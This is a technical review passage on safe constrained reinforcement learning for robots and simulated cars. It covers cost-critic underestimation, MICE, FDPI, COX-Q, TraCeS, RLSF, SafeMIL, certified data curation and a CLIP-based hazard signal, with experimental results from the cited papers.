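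The cost critic also makes errors. It usually learns from targets that add the cost of the current step to its own discounted prediction for the next state, so an error in one state spreads to the states before it. With a discount factor of 0.99, if every target is too low by 0.05, the critic's predictions end up too low by 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5. Rare costs make learning harder, because nearly all of the critic's training examples have a cost of zero.

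Selection error can appear even when every estimate is right on average. Suppose ten actions all have a true future cost of 5, and the critic's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 2. An algorithm that picks the action with the lowest estimate tends to pick one whose error is well below zero. The lowest of the ten estimates averages about 1.9, and with a hundred actions it would average about 0. In ordinary reinforcement learning, choosing the action with the highest estimated reward leads to reward estimates that are too high. Training a neural network policy has a similar effect, even though the policy does not compare a list of actions, because training moves it towards actions with low estimated costs.

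An experiment by Wagner and colleagues suggests that a better critic would not be enough to prevent violations. They ran their SB-TRPO algorithm both with a learned critic and with only recorded rewards and costs. At the same settings, the version without a critic was safer but earned less reward. When they required the version with a critic to achieve 80% of the possible cost reduction instead of 75%, the two reached similar levels of safety and reward. Violations therefore persisted without the critic, at least with a cost limit of zero.

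### How a low reading passes through the multiplier

Suppose the cost limit is 25 and the cost estimate in a Lagrangian method is only 60% of the true cost. The multiplier rises while the estimate is above 25 and settles when the estimate equals 25. The true cost is then 25 / 0.6, or about 42. A PID controller may reach this point with less oscillation, but it uses the same estimate, so it settles at the same true cost. A plot of the estimated cost would show the policy meeting its limit.

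The outcome is different if the multiplier depends on the recorded cost of complete episodes and only the policy update uses the critic. If the critic's estimates are 60% of the true cost everywhere, the multiplier rises to about 1.7 times its usual value, and the true cost settles at 25. An uneven error is harder to correct. If the critic predicts the cost from pillars but not from vases, a larger multiplier makes the robot too cautious around pillars without teaching it to avoid vases.

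Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, had this problem with an agent that learns from camera images. Earlier work had set the multiplier from the critic's average prediction over stored states. When they tried this, the critic's bias was large enough to keep the agent from learning safe policies, and standard corrections did not help. They instead set the multiplier from the actual undiscounted cost of each training episode and kept the critic for the policy updates.

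With this change, their algorithm met the limit of 25 on nearly all of the six Safety Gym tasks tested, with three seeds each. It slightly exceeded the limit on Doggo Goal, where tripling the multiplier's learning rate made the policy much safer but reduced its reward.

### A memory of unsafe states

MICE targets uneven errors, in which a dangerous state looks no more costly than a safe one. It stores the states in which the previous iteration's policy incurred a cost. To save computation, it compresses each state with a fixed random matrix, which roughly preserves the distances between states. For each new state, MICE finds the ten nearest states in its memory and calculates a similarity to each:

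K = ξ / (distance² + ξ), with ξ = 0.001.

The similarity is 1 for an identical state, about 0.09 at a distance of 0.1 and about 0.001 at a distance of 1. The intrinsic cost, c_I, is the square root of the sum of the ten similarities. If all ten neighbours are at a distance of 0.1, it is 0.95, and if they are all at a distance of 1, it is 0.1. MICE then normalises these values and adds them to the critic's target:

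c + βc_I + γQ_C(s′, a′),

where c is the true cost of the step and β sets the weight of the intrinsic cost.

MICE adjusts β by comparing the critic's estimates with the discounted costs of recorded rollouts. It raises β when the estimates are too low and lowers it, to zero if necessary, when they are too high. Gao and colleagues combine the method with CPO and with PID Lagrangian updates.

The idea resembles the cost shaping in the original CPO experiments, but MICE looks up past violations instead of training a network to predict upcoming ones. MICE needs the true cost of every step to decide which states to store, so it could not work directly with TraCeS's labels, which cover whole runs. For noisy step costs, Gao and colleagues suggest storing states whose expected future cost exceeds a threshold, which averages out some of the noise.

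### What the theory covers

Gao and colleagues prove a bound on the cost of the policy after an update:

J_C(π′) ≤ d − I + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)².

This is CPO's bound with an extra term, I, the weighted intrinsic cost that the new policy is expected to accumulate. In the earlier CPO example, the last term was about 140. An I of 10 would reduce the permitted excess to 130, so the bound would still exclude no policy when the discounted cost cannot exceed 100.

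The proof also assumes that the intrinsic cost is the same on the old policy's states as on the new policy's, which is only approximately true. More importantly, the bound assumes exact cost advantages, so it has no term for the underestimation that MICE is supposed to correct. The bound shows that the intrinsic cost acts as a safety margin, but it doesn't show that the margin is large enough.

A second theorem states that the critic converges to the correct values in finite problems if the critic is a lookup table, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the intrinsic cost fades to zero. Other proofs assume a bound on the estimation error instead of this fading. MICE makes the intrinsic cost fade by multiplying β by γⁿ at the nth update. With γ = 0.99, this factor is 0.37 at the 100th update and 0.007 at the 500th. If a neural network critic still underestimates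 cost by then, MICE has almost no way to correct it.

### Measured bias, and why a larger constant did not help

Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four Safety Gym navigation tasks and four locomotion tasks with speed limits, using a cost limit of 25, 10 million training steps and six seeds. On the navigation tasks, MICE violated the limit less than the other methods and got similar or higher rewards. On the locomotion tasks, its average cost stayed within the limit throughout training. Saute RL and a related method, Simmer, were about as safe there but got lower rewards. The paper reports these results as learning curves without a table of costs, which makes the size of the improvement hard to judge.

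Gao and colleagues also measured the estimation error directly by comparing each critic's estimate with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the same policy. The critics of both CPO and the PID Lagrangian method consistently underestimated cost, while MICE's error approached zero. Training two cost critics and using the higher estimate removed only part of the bias. Gao and colleagues attribute the rest to remaining correlation between the two networks.

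These measurements are good evidence that ordinary critics underestimate cost, but weaker evidence that selection is the reason, because CPO and the PID Lagrangian method do not train their critics on the lowest-cost action among several. Ordinary critic error could produce the same pattern.

In another test, Gao and colleagues replaced the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. All three versions performed worse than MICE, and the constant of 5 led to more violations than the constant of 3. MICE probably helps because it adds cost in the right places, not just because it raises estimates overall. An advantage compares actions in the same state, and a constant raises the estimates for all of them equally, so it can increase the policy's estimated cost without indicating which action leads to a hazard.

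### Safer policies leave fewer violations to learn from

MICE fills its memory with recent violations, so it has less to store as the policy becomes safer. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a general form of this problem. A safer policy produces fewer violating samples, so its predictions of danger become less accurate, which then makes the policy less safe.

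Their predictor estimates

F(s) = E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps until the first violation. It is 1 in a violating state and 0 if no violation ever happens. With γ = 0.97, as in their experiments, a violation exactly 10 steps away gives 0.74 and one 100 steps away gives 0.05. If N has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the learner averages K rollouts from the same state, the expected relative error is at most

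|ln γ| σ / √K + (ln γ)² σ² / γ^μ.

A second theorem shows that, under certain assumptions, σ is at least as large for a safer policy.

A random walk illustrates the effect. A hazard lies 10 steps to the right, and the agent steps right with probability p and left otherwise. The mean number of steps to the hazard is 10/(2p − 1), and the variance is 40p(1 − p)/(2p − 1)³. (Yang and colleagues' version of the example multiplies the variance by the distance twice, which overstates it but does not change the direction of the effect.) With 100 rollouts and γ = 0.97, the results are:

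| | p = 0.9 | p = 0.6 (safer) |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps to the hazard | 12.5 | 50 |
| Standard deviation | 2.7 | 35 |
| Violating samples | 8% | 2% |
| Bound on the relative error | 2% | 520% |
| Average relative error | 0.6% | 5% |

The bound is much too loose to predict the error, but the error does rise about eightfold. The theorem covers only policies that are at least as likely to approach the danger as to move away from it at each step, so it does not apply to a policy that has become truly safe. It also does not determine whether the estimates will be too high or too low.

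The proposed remedy, feasible dual policy iteration (FDPI), trains a second policy to cause violations while staying similar to the main one. Once more than 95% of states look safe, the second policy starts collecting half of the samples, without changing the total number.

FDPI then weights each of these samples by how likely the main policy would have been to produce it. The weights multiply from step to step and can quickly shrink to nearly zero. To limit this, FDPI keeps the KL divergence between the two policies at or below 5. This limit is loose, since at a divergence of 5 a typical action of the second policy is about 150 times less likely under the main policy.

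Yang and colleagues tested FDPI on 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a limit of zero, five seeds and 2 million steps. Without the second policy, violating samples made up less than 1% of the stored data on nearly all tasks. With it, their share was about ten times higher on most tasks. Yang and colleagues checked the predictor's accuracy on four tasks, and its errors were much more tightly clustered around zero with the second policy. The table shows the main policy's results over the last 10% of training:

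| Task | Cost without second policy | Cost with it | Reward without second policy | Reward with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 0.61 | 0.09 | 26.5 | 25.8 |
| PointPush | 0.78 | 0.44 | 19.1 | 22.7 |
| Hopper | 2.23 | 0.33 | 2948 | 3119 |
| Humanoid | 0.09 | 0.01 | 5351 | 5270 |

The average cost fell on all four tasks, which fits the claim that more examples of violations lead to a safer policy, but only the drop on PointGoal is clearly larger than the variation between seeds. The examples still have to resemble what the main policy would do. When Yang and colleagues doubled the permitted KL divergence to 10, the average cost across eight tasks rose from 0.3% to 6% of PPO's, and the reward on CarPush fell to almost zero.

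FDPI causes violations on purpose, so Yang and colleagues intend it for simulators. A robot that learns in the real world cannot safely collect data this way, although poor predictions of danger could do the most harm there.

### COX-Q: learning from stored experience

Off-policy algorithms reuse data from earlier policies, so they need far fewer interactions with the environment than CPO or PPO-Lagrangian. But their critics have to evaluate the current policy using that older data. These algorithms also often collect data with a separate exploration policy, so training can be more dangerous than the learned policy's performance suggests. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) addresses both problems with an algorithm called COX-Q.

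To counter underestimation, COX-Q trains several critics that each predict a range of possible future costs. It pools their predictions and discards the lowest before averaging the rest. Suppose one critic predicts 0, 0, 2, 6 and 12, and another predicts 0, 1, 3, 7 and 11. The average of all ten is 4.2, and dropping the two lowest raises it to 5.25.

COX-Q also limits exploration. When the predicted cost is below the limit, the agent tries actions that seem likely to earn more reward, but it shrinks any change that would push the predicted cost over the limit. If the limit is 10, the predicted cost is 8 and the full change would add 4, COX-Q makes half the change. When the predicted cost is above the limit, the agent explores only in directions that should neither raise cost nor lower reward.

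These rules depend on the critic's accuracy. If the true cost in the example is 12 instead of 8, there is no slack to use. Li and colleagues acknowledge that exploration costs are uncontrolled while the critic is inaccurate, especially early in training. As a partial safeguard, COX-Q reduces the largest permitted change when recently recorded costs exceed the limit.

On four locomotion tasks with a limit of 5, COX-Q's final policies had almost no cost, and its training cost stayed near or below the limit. On five navigation tasks with a limit of 10, where costs are rarer, discarding predictions could hold back learning, so Li and colleagues kept all the predictions and used a cautious average of the higher ones. Early in training, the critic still underestimated cost and the policies exceeded the limit. Later, the bias approached zero and the costs fell below the limit.

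Changing the exploration rule made little difference on the navigation tasks. In the first 200,000 steps, the exploration directions favored by reward and cost conflicted less than 10% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that when costs are sparse, underestimating cost is a bigger obstacle than exploration.

They also tested COX-Q in simulated traffic, training each method once per scenario for 512,000 steps. The table shows the number of collisions in 2,000 test drives and the total number of collisions and off-road events during training. CAL is an earlier method with a conservative cost critic, and ORAC explores optimistically without limiting the cost of exploration.

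| Method | Overtaking | Intersection | T-junction | Unsafe events in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with PID | 331 | 183 | 195 | 14,179 |
| SAC-Lag | 194 | 33 | 55 | 5,290 |
| CAL | 186 | 23 | 36 | 3,958 |
| ORAC | 97 | 18 | 28 | 10,641 |
| COX-Q | 99 | 12 | 21 | 4,582 |

COX-Q had about as many test collisions as ORAC or fewer, and less than half as many unsafe events in training. In the overtaking scenario, ORAC ran out of time in 887 drives, while COX-Q never did. But CAL was the safest during training, and no method came close to meeting the cost limit of 0.01. With a cost of 10 per collision and no discounting, that limit would allow one collision in 1,000 drives, and COX-Q had between 6 and 50.

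### When the costs change

A cost critic learns a single number that combines where the policy will go with the cost of being there. If the hazards move, the critic has to relearn both. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) separates the two in an algorithm called SafeDSR.

A successor representation predicts how often the agent will visit each state, with later visits discounted. Multiplying each state's predicted visits by its cost and adding the results gives the expected cost. Suppose the representation predicts that a robot will make 6 discounted visits to the left corridor, 3 to the middle one and 1 to the right one. If a hazard in the middle corridor has a cost of 1 per step, the expected cost is 3. If the hazard moves to the left corridor, the estimate becomes 6 without any new rollouts.

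SafeDSR replaces the list of states with learned features so that it can handle continuous positions. The cost of a step is a weighted sum of these features, and if costs change, SafeDSR can refit the weights by supervised learning. Even steps with no cost provide information about where the agent goes. This may help when violations are rare, although the agent still needs examples of unsafe steps to learn the cost weights. Like the camera-based method from 2022, SafeDSR sets its multiplier from the recorded cost of each episode.

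Girstl and colleagues tested SafeDSR in grid worlds with one, two or three rooms, using a cost limit of 5 and ten seeds. They mainly measured the share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal within the limit. With one room, PID Lagrangian methods reached over 80%, compared with about 70% for SafeDSR. With more rooms, only SafeDSR found safe routes consistently, reaching over 60% with two rooms and over 30% with three. They tuned SafeDSR for these tasks but ran the established methods at their default settings. SafeDSR also took a random action a quarter of the time, which probably helped it find routes around the hazards.

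Girstl and colleagues then changed the hazards after training. In one test, they replaced a diamond-shaped hazard area with a larger square, and in another, they swapped the safe and unsafe areas. Refitting the reward and cost weights was enough for the agent to find new routes, though they show these as sample paths instead of comparing costs before and after.

The predicted visits still describe the old policy, so they become less accurate as the agent changes its route. The agent also has the least data on the areas that the old costs taught it to avoid, so its cost estimates there can be wrong. Girstl and colleagues reduced this problem by first training the features on random observations from the whole grid; without that step, retraining the full model on the new costs sometimes made performance worse. They expect the method to be hard to scale to complex environments, where a weighted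 sum of learned features may not describe the costs well.

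## TraCeS: learning the cost from verdicts on whole runs

MICE and the related methods in the previous section can misjudge future costs, but they receive the true cost of every step they take. TraCeS, which Low and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, receives only accept-or-reject verdicts on whole runs, so it has to learn both what is dangerous and how much danger is acceptable.

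### Labels for runs, prefixes and segments

Papers on this problem usually call a run a trajectory, and their labels differ in how much of the run they cover. Suppose the hidden limit is 25 unsafe steps and a robot takes its 26th at step 430 of a 1,000-step run. A trajectory label covers the whole run, so this run fails. A prefix label covers the run from its start to some later step, so the 420-step prefix passes and the 440-step prefix fails. A segment label covers a stretch from anywhere in the run, such as steps 401 to 450, and often records whether anything unsafe happened during that stretch rather than whether the run exceeded the limit.

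TraCeS learns from labels on trajectories and their prefixes. It assumes that once a run has failed, nothing the agent does later can make it acceptable. Crashes, entries into forbidden areas and exceeded cost budgets fit this assumption. A limit on average speed does not, because a slow second half can make up for a fast first half.

### From one verdict to a cost for every step

Let Pₜ be the estimated probability that a run is still acceptable after step t. TraCeS gives each step a credit, Pₜ / Pₜ₋₁, which is the factor by which that step changes the probability. The first step's credit is simply P₁. Multiplying all the credits gives the probability for the whole run, and taking the negative logarithm of each credit turns the product into a sum of step costs:

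| Step | Probability of no violation so far | Credit | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.947 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.333 | 1.10 |

The third step cuts the probability to a third of its previous value, so the violation most likely happened there. The costs add up to 1.20, which is −ln 0.30.

A recurrent network estimates the credits. It processes the run one step at a time and keeps a short summary of the steps so far. For each step, it outputs a probability distribution over the learned cost, which cannot be negative. The probability of no violation can therefore only stay the same or fall, as the assumption requires. TraCeS also caps each step's cost at 7 to keep training stable.

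Training needs only the labels. The network adds up its costs over a labelled prefix, converts the total to a probability and adjusts its parameters to make the actual verdict more likely. The label on a rejected run doesn't identify the step responsible, but the network can infer this from many runs. Steps that are common in accepted runs keep credits near 1, while steps that appear mainly in rejected runs get low credits.

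The costs TraCeS learns differ from the simulator's hidden ones. With a limit of 25, the first 25 unsafe steps leave the run acceptable and the 26th makes it fail, although it is no more dangerous than the others. Low and colleagues found that the learned costs usually peaked near the step where the true total crossed the limit. Because the learned cost of a step depends on what came before it, TraCeS also gives the network's summary to the policy and the cost critic. The summary plays a similar role to the running total of cost in the state-augmentation methods described earlier, except that the agent has to learn it.

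### A limit on the share of rejected runs

Since TraCeS does not know the cost limit, it requires a minimum share of acceptable runs, d, which was 0.9 in the main experiments. Ordinary constrained algorithms expect a limit on an average sum of costs, so TraCeS replaces this requirement with

E[ Σ learned cost ] ≤ −ln d ≈ 0.105.

Any policy that meets this condition also meets the original one, provided the estimated probabilities are accurate. This follows from Jensen's inequality applied to the logarithm. PPO-Lagrangian then trains the policy as if the learned cost were the real one.

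The replacement condition is much stricter than the original requirement. Suppose the network gives every good run a probability of 1 and every bad run a probability of 0.01. The original requirement would allow about 10% of runs to be bad. Under the replacement, each bad run has a learned cost of 4.6, so only 2.3% can be bad. Even with this stricter condition, when Low and colleagues lowered d to 0.5, the average true cost exceeded 25 on all four tasks they tried.

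Labelling every run would take a lot of work, so TraCeS collects verdicts on the runs whose total learned cost is most uncertain relative to its size. A run with an estimated cost of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 takes priority over one with a cost of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. Once at least 20 new runs have labels, TraCeS retrains the network on old and new labels. The network itself predicts the uncertainty in the cost, so if its estimate for some kind of run is wrong but its predicted uncertainty is low, those runs may never be labelled.

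### Twelve tasks with full, partial and no knowledge of cost

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on four Circle tasks, four locomotion tasks with speed limits and four Run tasks, in which a robot runs down an avenue between safety boundaries. The hidden limit was always 25. The simulator supplied a verdict for every 20 steps of a labelled run, or every 5 steps on the Run tasks, so a labelled run on Ant came with 50 verdicts. The researchers also pretrained the network on existing labelled data.

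One comparison method was PPO with PID control, which was given the true cost and the limit. Another, RLSF, which Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) introduced in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, was given the limit but had to learn the cost. Low and colleagues also built a simple method called C-T, which was given neither. It learns a cost for each step, ignoring earlier steps, and a separate number for the limit. Many combinations of cost and limit fit the same verdicts equally well, because adding 10 to both the limit and the total cost of every run changes none of the predictions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) instead fixes the limit in its model at 0 and learns only the cost.

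The table shows rewards, with true costs in brackets, averaged over eight seeds:

| Task | PPO with PID (full knowledge) | RLSF (limit only) | C-T (neither) | TraCeS (neither) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 46.8 (29.4) | 41.9 (1.6) | 40.2 (25.3) | 43.2 (16.2) |
| PointCircle2 | 41.3 (22.8) | 39.9 (2.6) | 40.2 (22.7) | 41.1 (19.8) |
| CarCircle1 | 17.9 (23.7) | 14.3 (33.8) | 18.0 (28.2) | 17.4 (11.3) |
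| CarCircle2 | 14.9 (22.6) | 13.7 (20.2) | 15.3 (44.0) | 15.2 (11.9) |
| Ant | 3285 (12.8) | 2221 (5.8) | 3097 (20.3) | 2885 (19.5) |
| HalfCheetah | 3008 (3.6) | 2469 (0.5) | 2624 (99.7) | 2373 (22.4) |
| Hopper | 1357 (12.7) | 1578 (20.4) | 1620 (284.2) | 1611 (17.1) |
| Walker2d | 2563 (14.0) | 2798 (0.3) | 2491 (16.7) | 2211 (24.1) |
| AntRun | 676 (22.6) | – | 655 (33.3) | 591 (21.4) |
| BallRun | 455 (3.7) | – | 486 (35.3) | 457 (24.7) |
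| CarRun | 568 (14.8) | – | 569 (13.3) | 568 (23.3) |
| DroneRun | 450 (10.2) | – | 446 (18.1) | 440 (13.6) |

TraCeS met the limit on all twelve tasks, C-T on five, and RLSF on seven of the eight that its software supports. With full knowledge of the cost, PPO with PID met the limit on eleven tasks and PPO-Lagrangian on seven. This does not mean that knowing less makes an agent safer, because PPO-Lagrangian aims for an average cost of exactly 25 and can easily finish slightly above it, while the strict condition in TraCeS probably leaves a margin.

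On eight tasks, TraCeS earned at least 92% of the reward of PPO with PID, which has full knowledge of the cost. On Ant, AntRun, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, it earned 12% to 21% less than PPO with PID. Excess caution does not explain all of this shortfall, because on HalfCheetah, where the shortfall was largest, TraCeS also had six times the cost of PPO with PID. The learned cost probably discouraged some harmless behaviour on that task.

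The reported averages also omit the share of acceptable runs, which is what TraCeS constrains. An average cost of 24.7 on BallRun is within the limit of 25, but it does not show how many runs exceeded that limit.

### Fewer verdicts, and verdicts only at the end

In the main experiments, TraCeS used between about 2,600 and 8,800 labelled runs per task. With only 1,000, it still met the limit on all twelve tasks, while C-T met it on two. Having fewer labels mainly lowered the reward, which fell by a quarter on Walker2d. The choice of runs also mattered on some tasks. When Low and colleagues picked the 1,000 runs at random, the average cost rose to about 31 on both Hopper and BallRun.

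Spacing the verdicts further apart did more harm. When verdicts came every 100 steps instead of every 20, the cost rose from 22.6 to 28.0 on Walker2d and from 18.0 to 26.3 on Hopper, though Ant was unaffected. Low and colleagues then gave TraCeS a single verdict at the end of each run and raised the number of labelled runs to 5,000. TraCeS met the limit on Ant and CarRun, slightly exceeded it on AntRun (26.6) and reached twice the limit on HalfCheetah (50.8). Its success on all twelve tasks therefore depended partly on knowing roughly when each run failed.

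TraCeS can work without the initial training on existing data. Starting from a random network, it met the limit on all four tasks tested, though usually with less reward. But the agent then has to produce unacceptable runs before it can learn what makes them unacceptable. Low and colleagues acknowledge that TraCeS aims for a safe final policy and does not prevent violations during training.

### Wrong labels and human labels

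To imitate a careless labeller, Low and colleagues flipped a fixed share of the verdicts at random, using 1,000 labelled runs per task. The table again shows reward, with cost in brackets:

| Task | No errors | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2522 (16.3) | 2607 (15.9) | 2293 (24.4) | 2346 (17.2) |
| Hopper | 1426 (18.0) | 1344 (33.9) | 1373 (27.3) | 1310 (49.0) |
| AntRun | 494 (23.0) | 469 (21.0) | 364 (18.8) | 310 (25.8) |
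| CarRun | 566 (21.4) | 544 (17.8) | 532 (11.7) | 457 (27.4) |

Low and colleagues conclude that TraCeS tolerates error rates of up to 10%. That holds for three of the tasks, but Hopper was already over the limit at 5%. Its costs varied widely between seeds, however. On AntRun and CarRun, error rates below 20% mainly made the policy more cautious. Low and colleagues explain this caution with the same inequality as before, since noisier predictions widen the gap between the strict condition and the original one.

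Random errors are also easier to handle than systematic ones, because they partly cancel out over many labels. A person who never notices one kind of danger makes the same mistake every time, and more labels from that person would only strengthen the network's prediction that the danger is acceptable.

Low and colleagues also ran a small test with a human labeller, who watched HalfCheetah and rejected any run in which it fell within 150 steps. With the ordinary reward switched off, the agent learned only from these verdicts, 100 per seed. Over three seeds with ten test runs each, the agent stayed upright in 67% of runs (20 of 30) with TraCeS, 50% (15) with RLSF and 33% (10) with C-T. With so few runs, the lead over RLSF could easily be due to chance. A fall is much easier to judge than the context-dependent driving that motivates the method.

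### RLSF: a known limit and a cautious bias

RLSF (Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback) assumes that every step has a cost of 0 or 1, and its labeller marks a segment as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step. The probability that a segment is safe is then the product of the probabilities for its steps, as in TraCeS, but in RLSF each step's probability depends only on the current state and action.

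Training on this product directly is unstable for long segments. If each of a thousand steps is 99% likely to be safe, the product is only about 0.00004. Chirra and colleagues therefore give each step the label of its segment and train an ordinary classifier on the individual steps.

Many of these step labels are wrong, but every error is a safe step labeled unsafe. An unsafe step always comes from an unsafe segment, so its label is correct, while a safe step is mislabeled whenever its segment is unsafe. With enough data, the classifier assigns a cost of 1 to any step that appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. If robots cross a harmless corner in 60 unsafe segments and 40 safe ones, RLSF treats the corner as dangerous.

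RLSF can overestimate cost but provably never underestimates it when the labels are correct, the data include examples of every state, and the classifier finds the best solution. This bias is the opposite of the one MICE tries to correct. Under these conditions, a policy that meets the limit under the learned cost also meets the true limit. In Low and colleagues' tests, RLSF's costs were between 0.3 and 5.8 on five of the eight tasks, far below the limit of 25, but its average cost on CarCircle1 was 33.8. Raising the limit slightly can recover some of the lost reward, but the guarantee fails if the increase is larger than the bias, and the size of the bias isn't known in advance.

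In their own experiments, with labels from a script, Chirra and colleagues report that RLSF came within about 80% of the performance of PPO-Lagrangian's best run on seven of eleven tasks. On the Circle and speed-limit tasks, one label covered a whole episode. On the Goal and Push tasks, the robot touches small obstacles only briefly, so they labelled every step separately. They did the same in a driving simulator, where an untrained policy was so unsafe that every longer segment would have failed, and the labels would not have shown which steps were dangerous.

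A learned cost function can be reused, unlike a verdict on a particular run. Chirra and colleagues trained one with the Point robot, leaving out information about the robot's own movement, and then used it to train the four-legged Doggo on the Goal task. With a cost limit of 40, Doggo's cost was 37.3, compared with 40.9 when it trained on the true cost. Its reward was slightly lower with the learned cost.

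### SafeMIL: when a piece of a bad run is harmless

TraCeS and RLSF collect new runs as the policy improves. Offline methods learn only from existing recordings, so training causes no further violations, but the agent cannot test its guesses. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) starts from recordings in which a safety monitor stopped some runs. It spreads each stop label over the earlier steps as estimated costs, then applies an ordinary constrained offline algorithm.

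*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) uses even less information. The algorithm receives 50 runs marked as risky and 200 unmarked runs, some safe and some risky, with no rewards, costs or limit. It learns a cost function that tends to give higher totals to the risky set than to the unmarked set. It then trains a policy to imitate the unmarked runs, giving less weight to those with a high learned cost.

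To save computation, SafeMIL trains on pieces of 5 or 10 steps instead of whole runs. This can make the labels wrong, unlike the truncation error described in the previous section. A run that ends in a collision also contains many harmless pieces, and each inherits the label "risky".

Burnwal and colleagues therefore compare groups of 128 pieces, called bags. Suppose 10% of the pieces from risky runs and 5% of the pieces from unmarked runs are dangerous. If the algorithm compares one piece from each set, the piece from the risky run is more dangerous only 9.5% of the time, and usually neither is dangerous. If it compares two bags of 128, the bag from the risky runs contains more dangerous pieces about 92% of the time.

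The experiments only partly support the need for large bags. On Swimmer, costs fell and then levelled off as the bags grew, but on Point Goal, bags of 1 and 8 were slightly safer than larger ones.

SafeMIL has no cost limit, so Burnwal and colleagues measured how far its cost exceeded that of COptiDICE, an offline method with access to the true rewards and costs. On the three speed-limit tasks, SafeMIL's excess was 0.9, 1.2 and 10.2, compared with 25.7, 6.9 and 60.4 for the best of the other imitation methods on each task. It was also the safest imitation method on Point Goal. But on Point Circle its excess was 39.2, compared with 4.8 for a method that learns from comparisons between runs.

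### Certified Safety Curation: a guarantee about the training data

None of these methods provides a measure of how reliable its learned cost is. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) keeps some verdicts back for an audit. Its method learns mainly from comparisons, in which a labeller picks the safer of two short segments. It uses these comparisons to train a network that scores individual states, then averages the state scores to score each recorded run. The policy imitates only the runs that score above a threshold.

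The audit uses 200 runs drawn at random from the recordings, each with a verdict on whether its cost exceeded the limit. At the highest threshold, the method keeps the top 15% of runs, so about 30 of the 200 fall in the selection. If four or fewer of those 30 are unsafe, the method certifies that at most 25% of the selection is unsafe, because the chance of finding so few would be just under 10% if exactly a quarter of the selection were unsafe. It then tries lower thresholds, which keep more data, until one fails the test. If the highest threshold fails, the method issues no certificate and returns a cautious selection with a warning.

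The probability of issuing a false certificate is at most 10%, regardless of the quality of the scores. Haroon and Fleming repeated the random draw 2,000 times for each setting, and the highest rate of false certificates was 7.8%. But the 10% limit is on false certificates as a share of all draws, including those that end in a refusal. On Ant, the method issued certificates in fewer than 1% of draws, and all of them were false. A certificate is therefore weak evidence when the method would usually refuse one. Haroon and Fleming estimate how often the method would issue a certificate so that users can check whether this is the case.

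The policies met their limits on 12 of 15 tasks, although the method issued certificates on only four. Imitating only the runs that were truly within the limit also succeeded on 12, but this requires a verdict on every run. A classifier trained on the 200 verdicts alone succeeded on 11, so the comparisons directly contributed little to safety. They helped mainly by leaving the verdicts available for the audit.

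The certified data also helped Constrained Decision Transformer, an offline method that is given the true cost of every step. When trained on all the recordings, it met its limit on only five of the 15 tasks, and it exceeded the limit by nearly half on two of the four certified tasks. When Haroon and Fleming retrained it on certified selections from those four tasks, all 36 runs met the limit.

The guarantee covers only the selected runs, not the policy that imitates them. On Swimmer, only 14.5% of the selected runs were unsafe, but the policy's average cost was 58.9, almost three times the limit of 20. On two other tasks, even a policy that imitated only safe runs exceeded the limit.

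Wrong answers in the comparisons make the scores less accurate but don't invalidate the certificate. Haroon and Fleming flipped up to 30% of the answers, and the rate of false certificates never exceeded 10%. But the guarantee depends on the 200 audit verdicts, which they kept free of errors. If a labeller overlooked a fifth of the unsafe runs, a selection certified as at most 25% unsafe could be 31% unsafe. All the labels in these experiments came from the simulator's true cost, so how often people would make such mistakes is unknown.

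## A vision-language model as the hazard signal, and a test of six signal qualities

In nearly all the TraCeS and RLSF experiments, the safety labels came from a simulator's true cost. A pretrained AI model might supply a danger signal without such labels, because it has already learned from images and text what a crash looks like. The signal might also come earlier, since a camera can show a barrier before the car hits it, while the cost in most driving simulators stays at zero until the collision. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, September 2026) tested both possibilities on simulated cars.

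### From an image to a risk score

Tetteh and Fleming used CLIP, a model that converts images and sentences into vectors and gives similar vectors to an image and a sentence that describes it. They left CLIP frozen, meaning that they did not train it further. For the racing task, they wrote four sentences about good driving and four about danger, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". The danger score of an image is

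c_VLM = (u₋ + 1) / 2,

where u₋ is the average cosine similarity between the image and the four danger sentences. Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, so the score runs from 0 to 1. The same formula with the good-driving sentences turns their average similarity, u₊, into a safety score, r_VLM. The policy never receives the images. It drives using numerical measurements, and the scores only affect its training.

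The safety score adds a bonus to the reward at each step, and a confidence gate κ scales that bonus:

reward = r + 0.1 κ r_VLM, with κ = |2σ(s(u₊ − u₋ − m₀)) − 1|,

where σ is the logistic function. With the default settings, s = 100 and m₀ = 0, the gate is 0 when the image matches both groups of sentences equally well, and 0.85 when the similarities differ by 0.025. Because of the absolute value, it is also 0.85 when the image is closer to the danger sentences by the same amount. The gate measures how clearly an image matches one group better than the other, whichever group that is. A calibrated version sets m₀ to the median difference in 500 images from random driving, so that typical images earn almost no bonus. The gate does not affect the danger score or the simulator's cost.

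### The danger score in the multiplier

The danger score enters through the Lagrange multiplier, which normally rises and falls with the excess cost. Tetteh and Fleming replaced the excess with

(J_C − 25) + 0.01 (average c_VLM − 0.5),

averaging the danger score over each training epoch of 20,000 steps. On the racing task, the average score was 0.624, so the new term added about 0.0012. The measured cost typically differed from the limit by about 15. When Tetteh and Fleming replayed the updates from 189 training runs without the danger term, the multiplier never changed by more than 0.0004.

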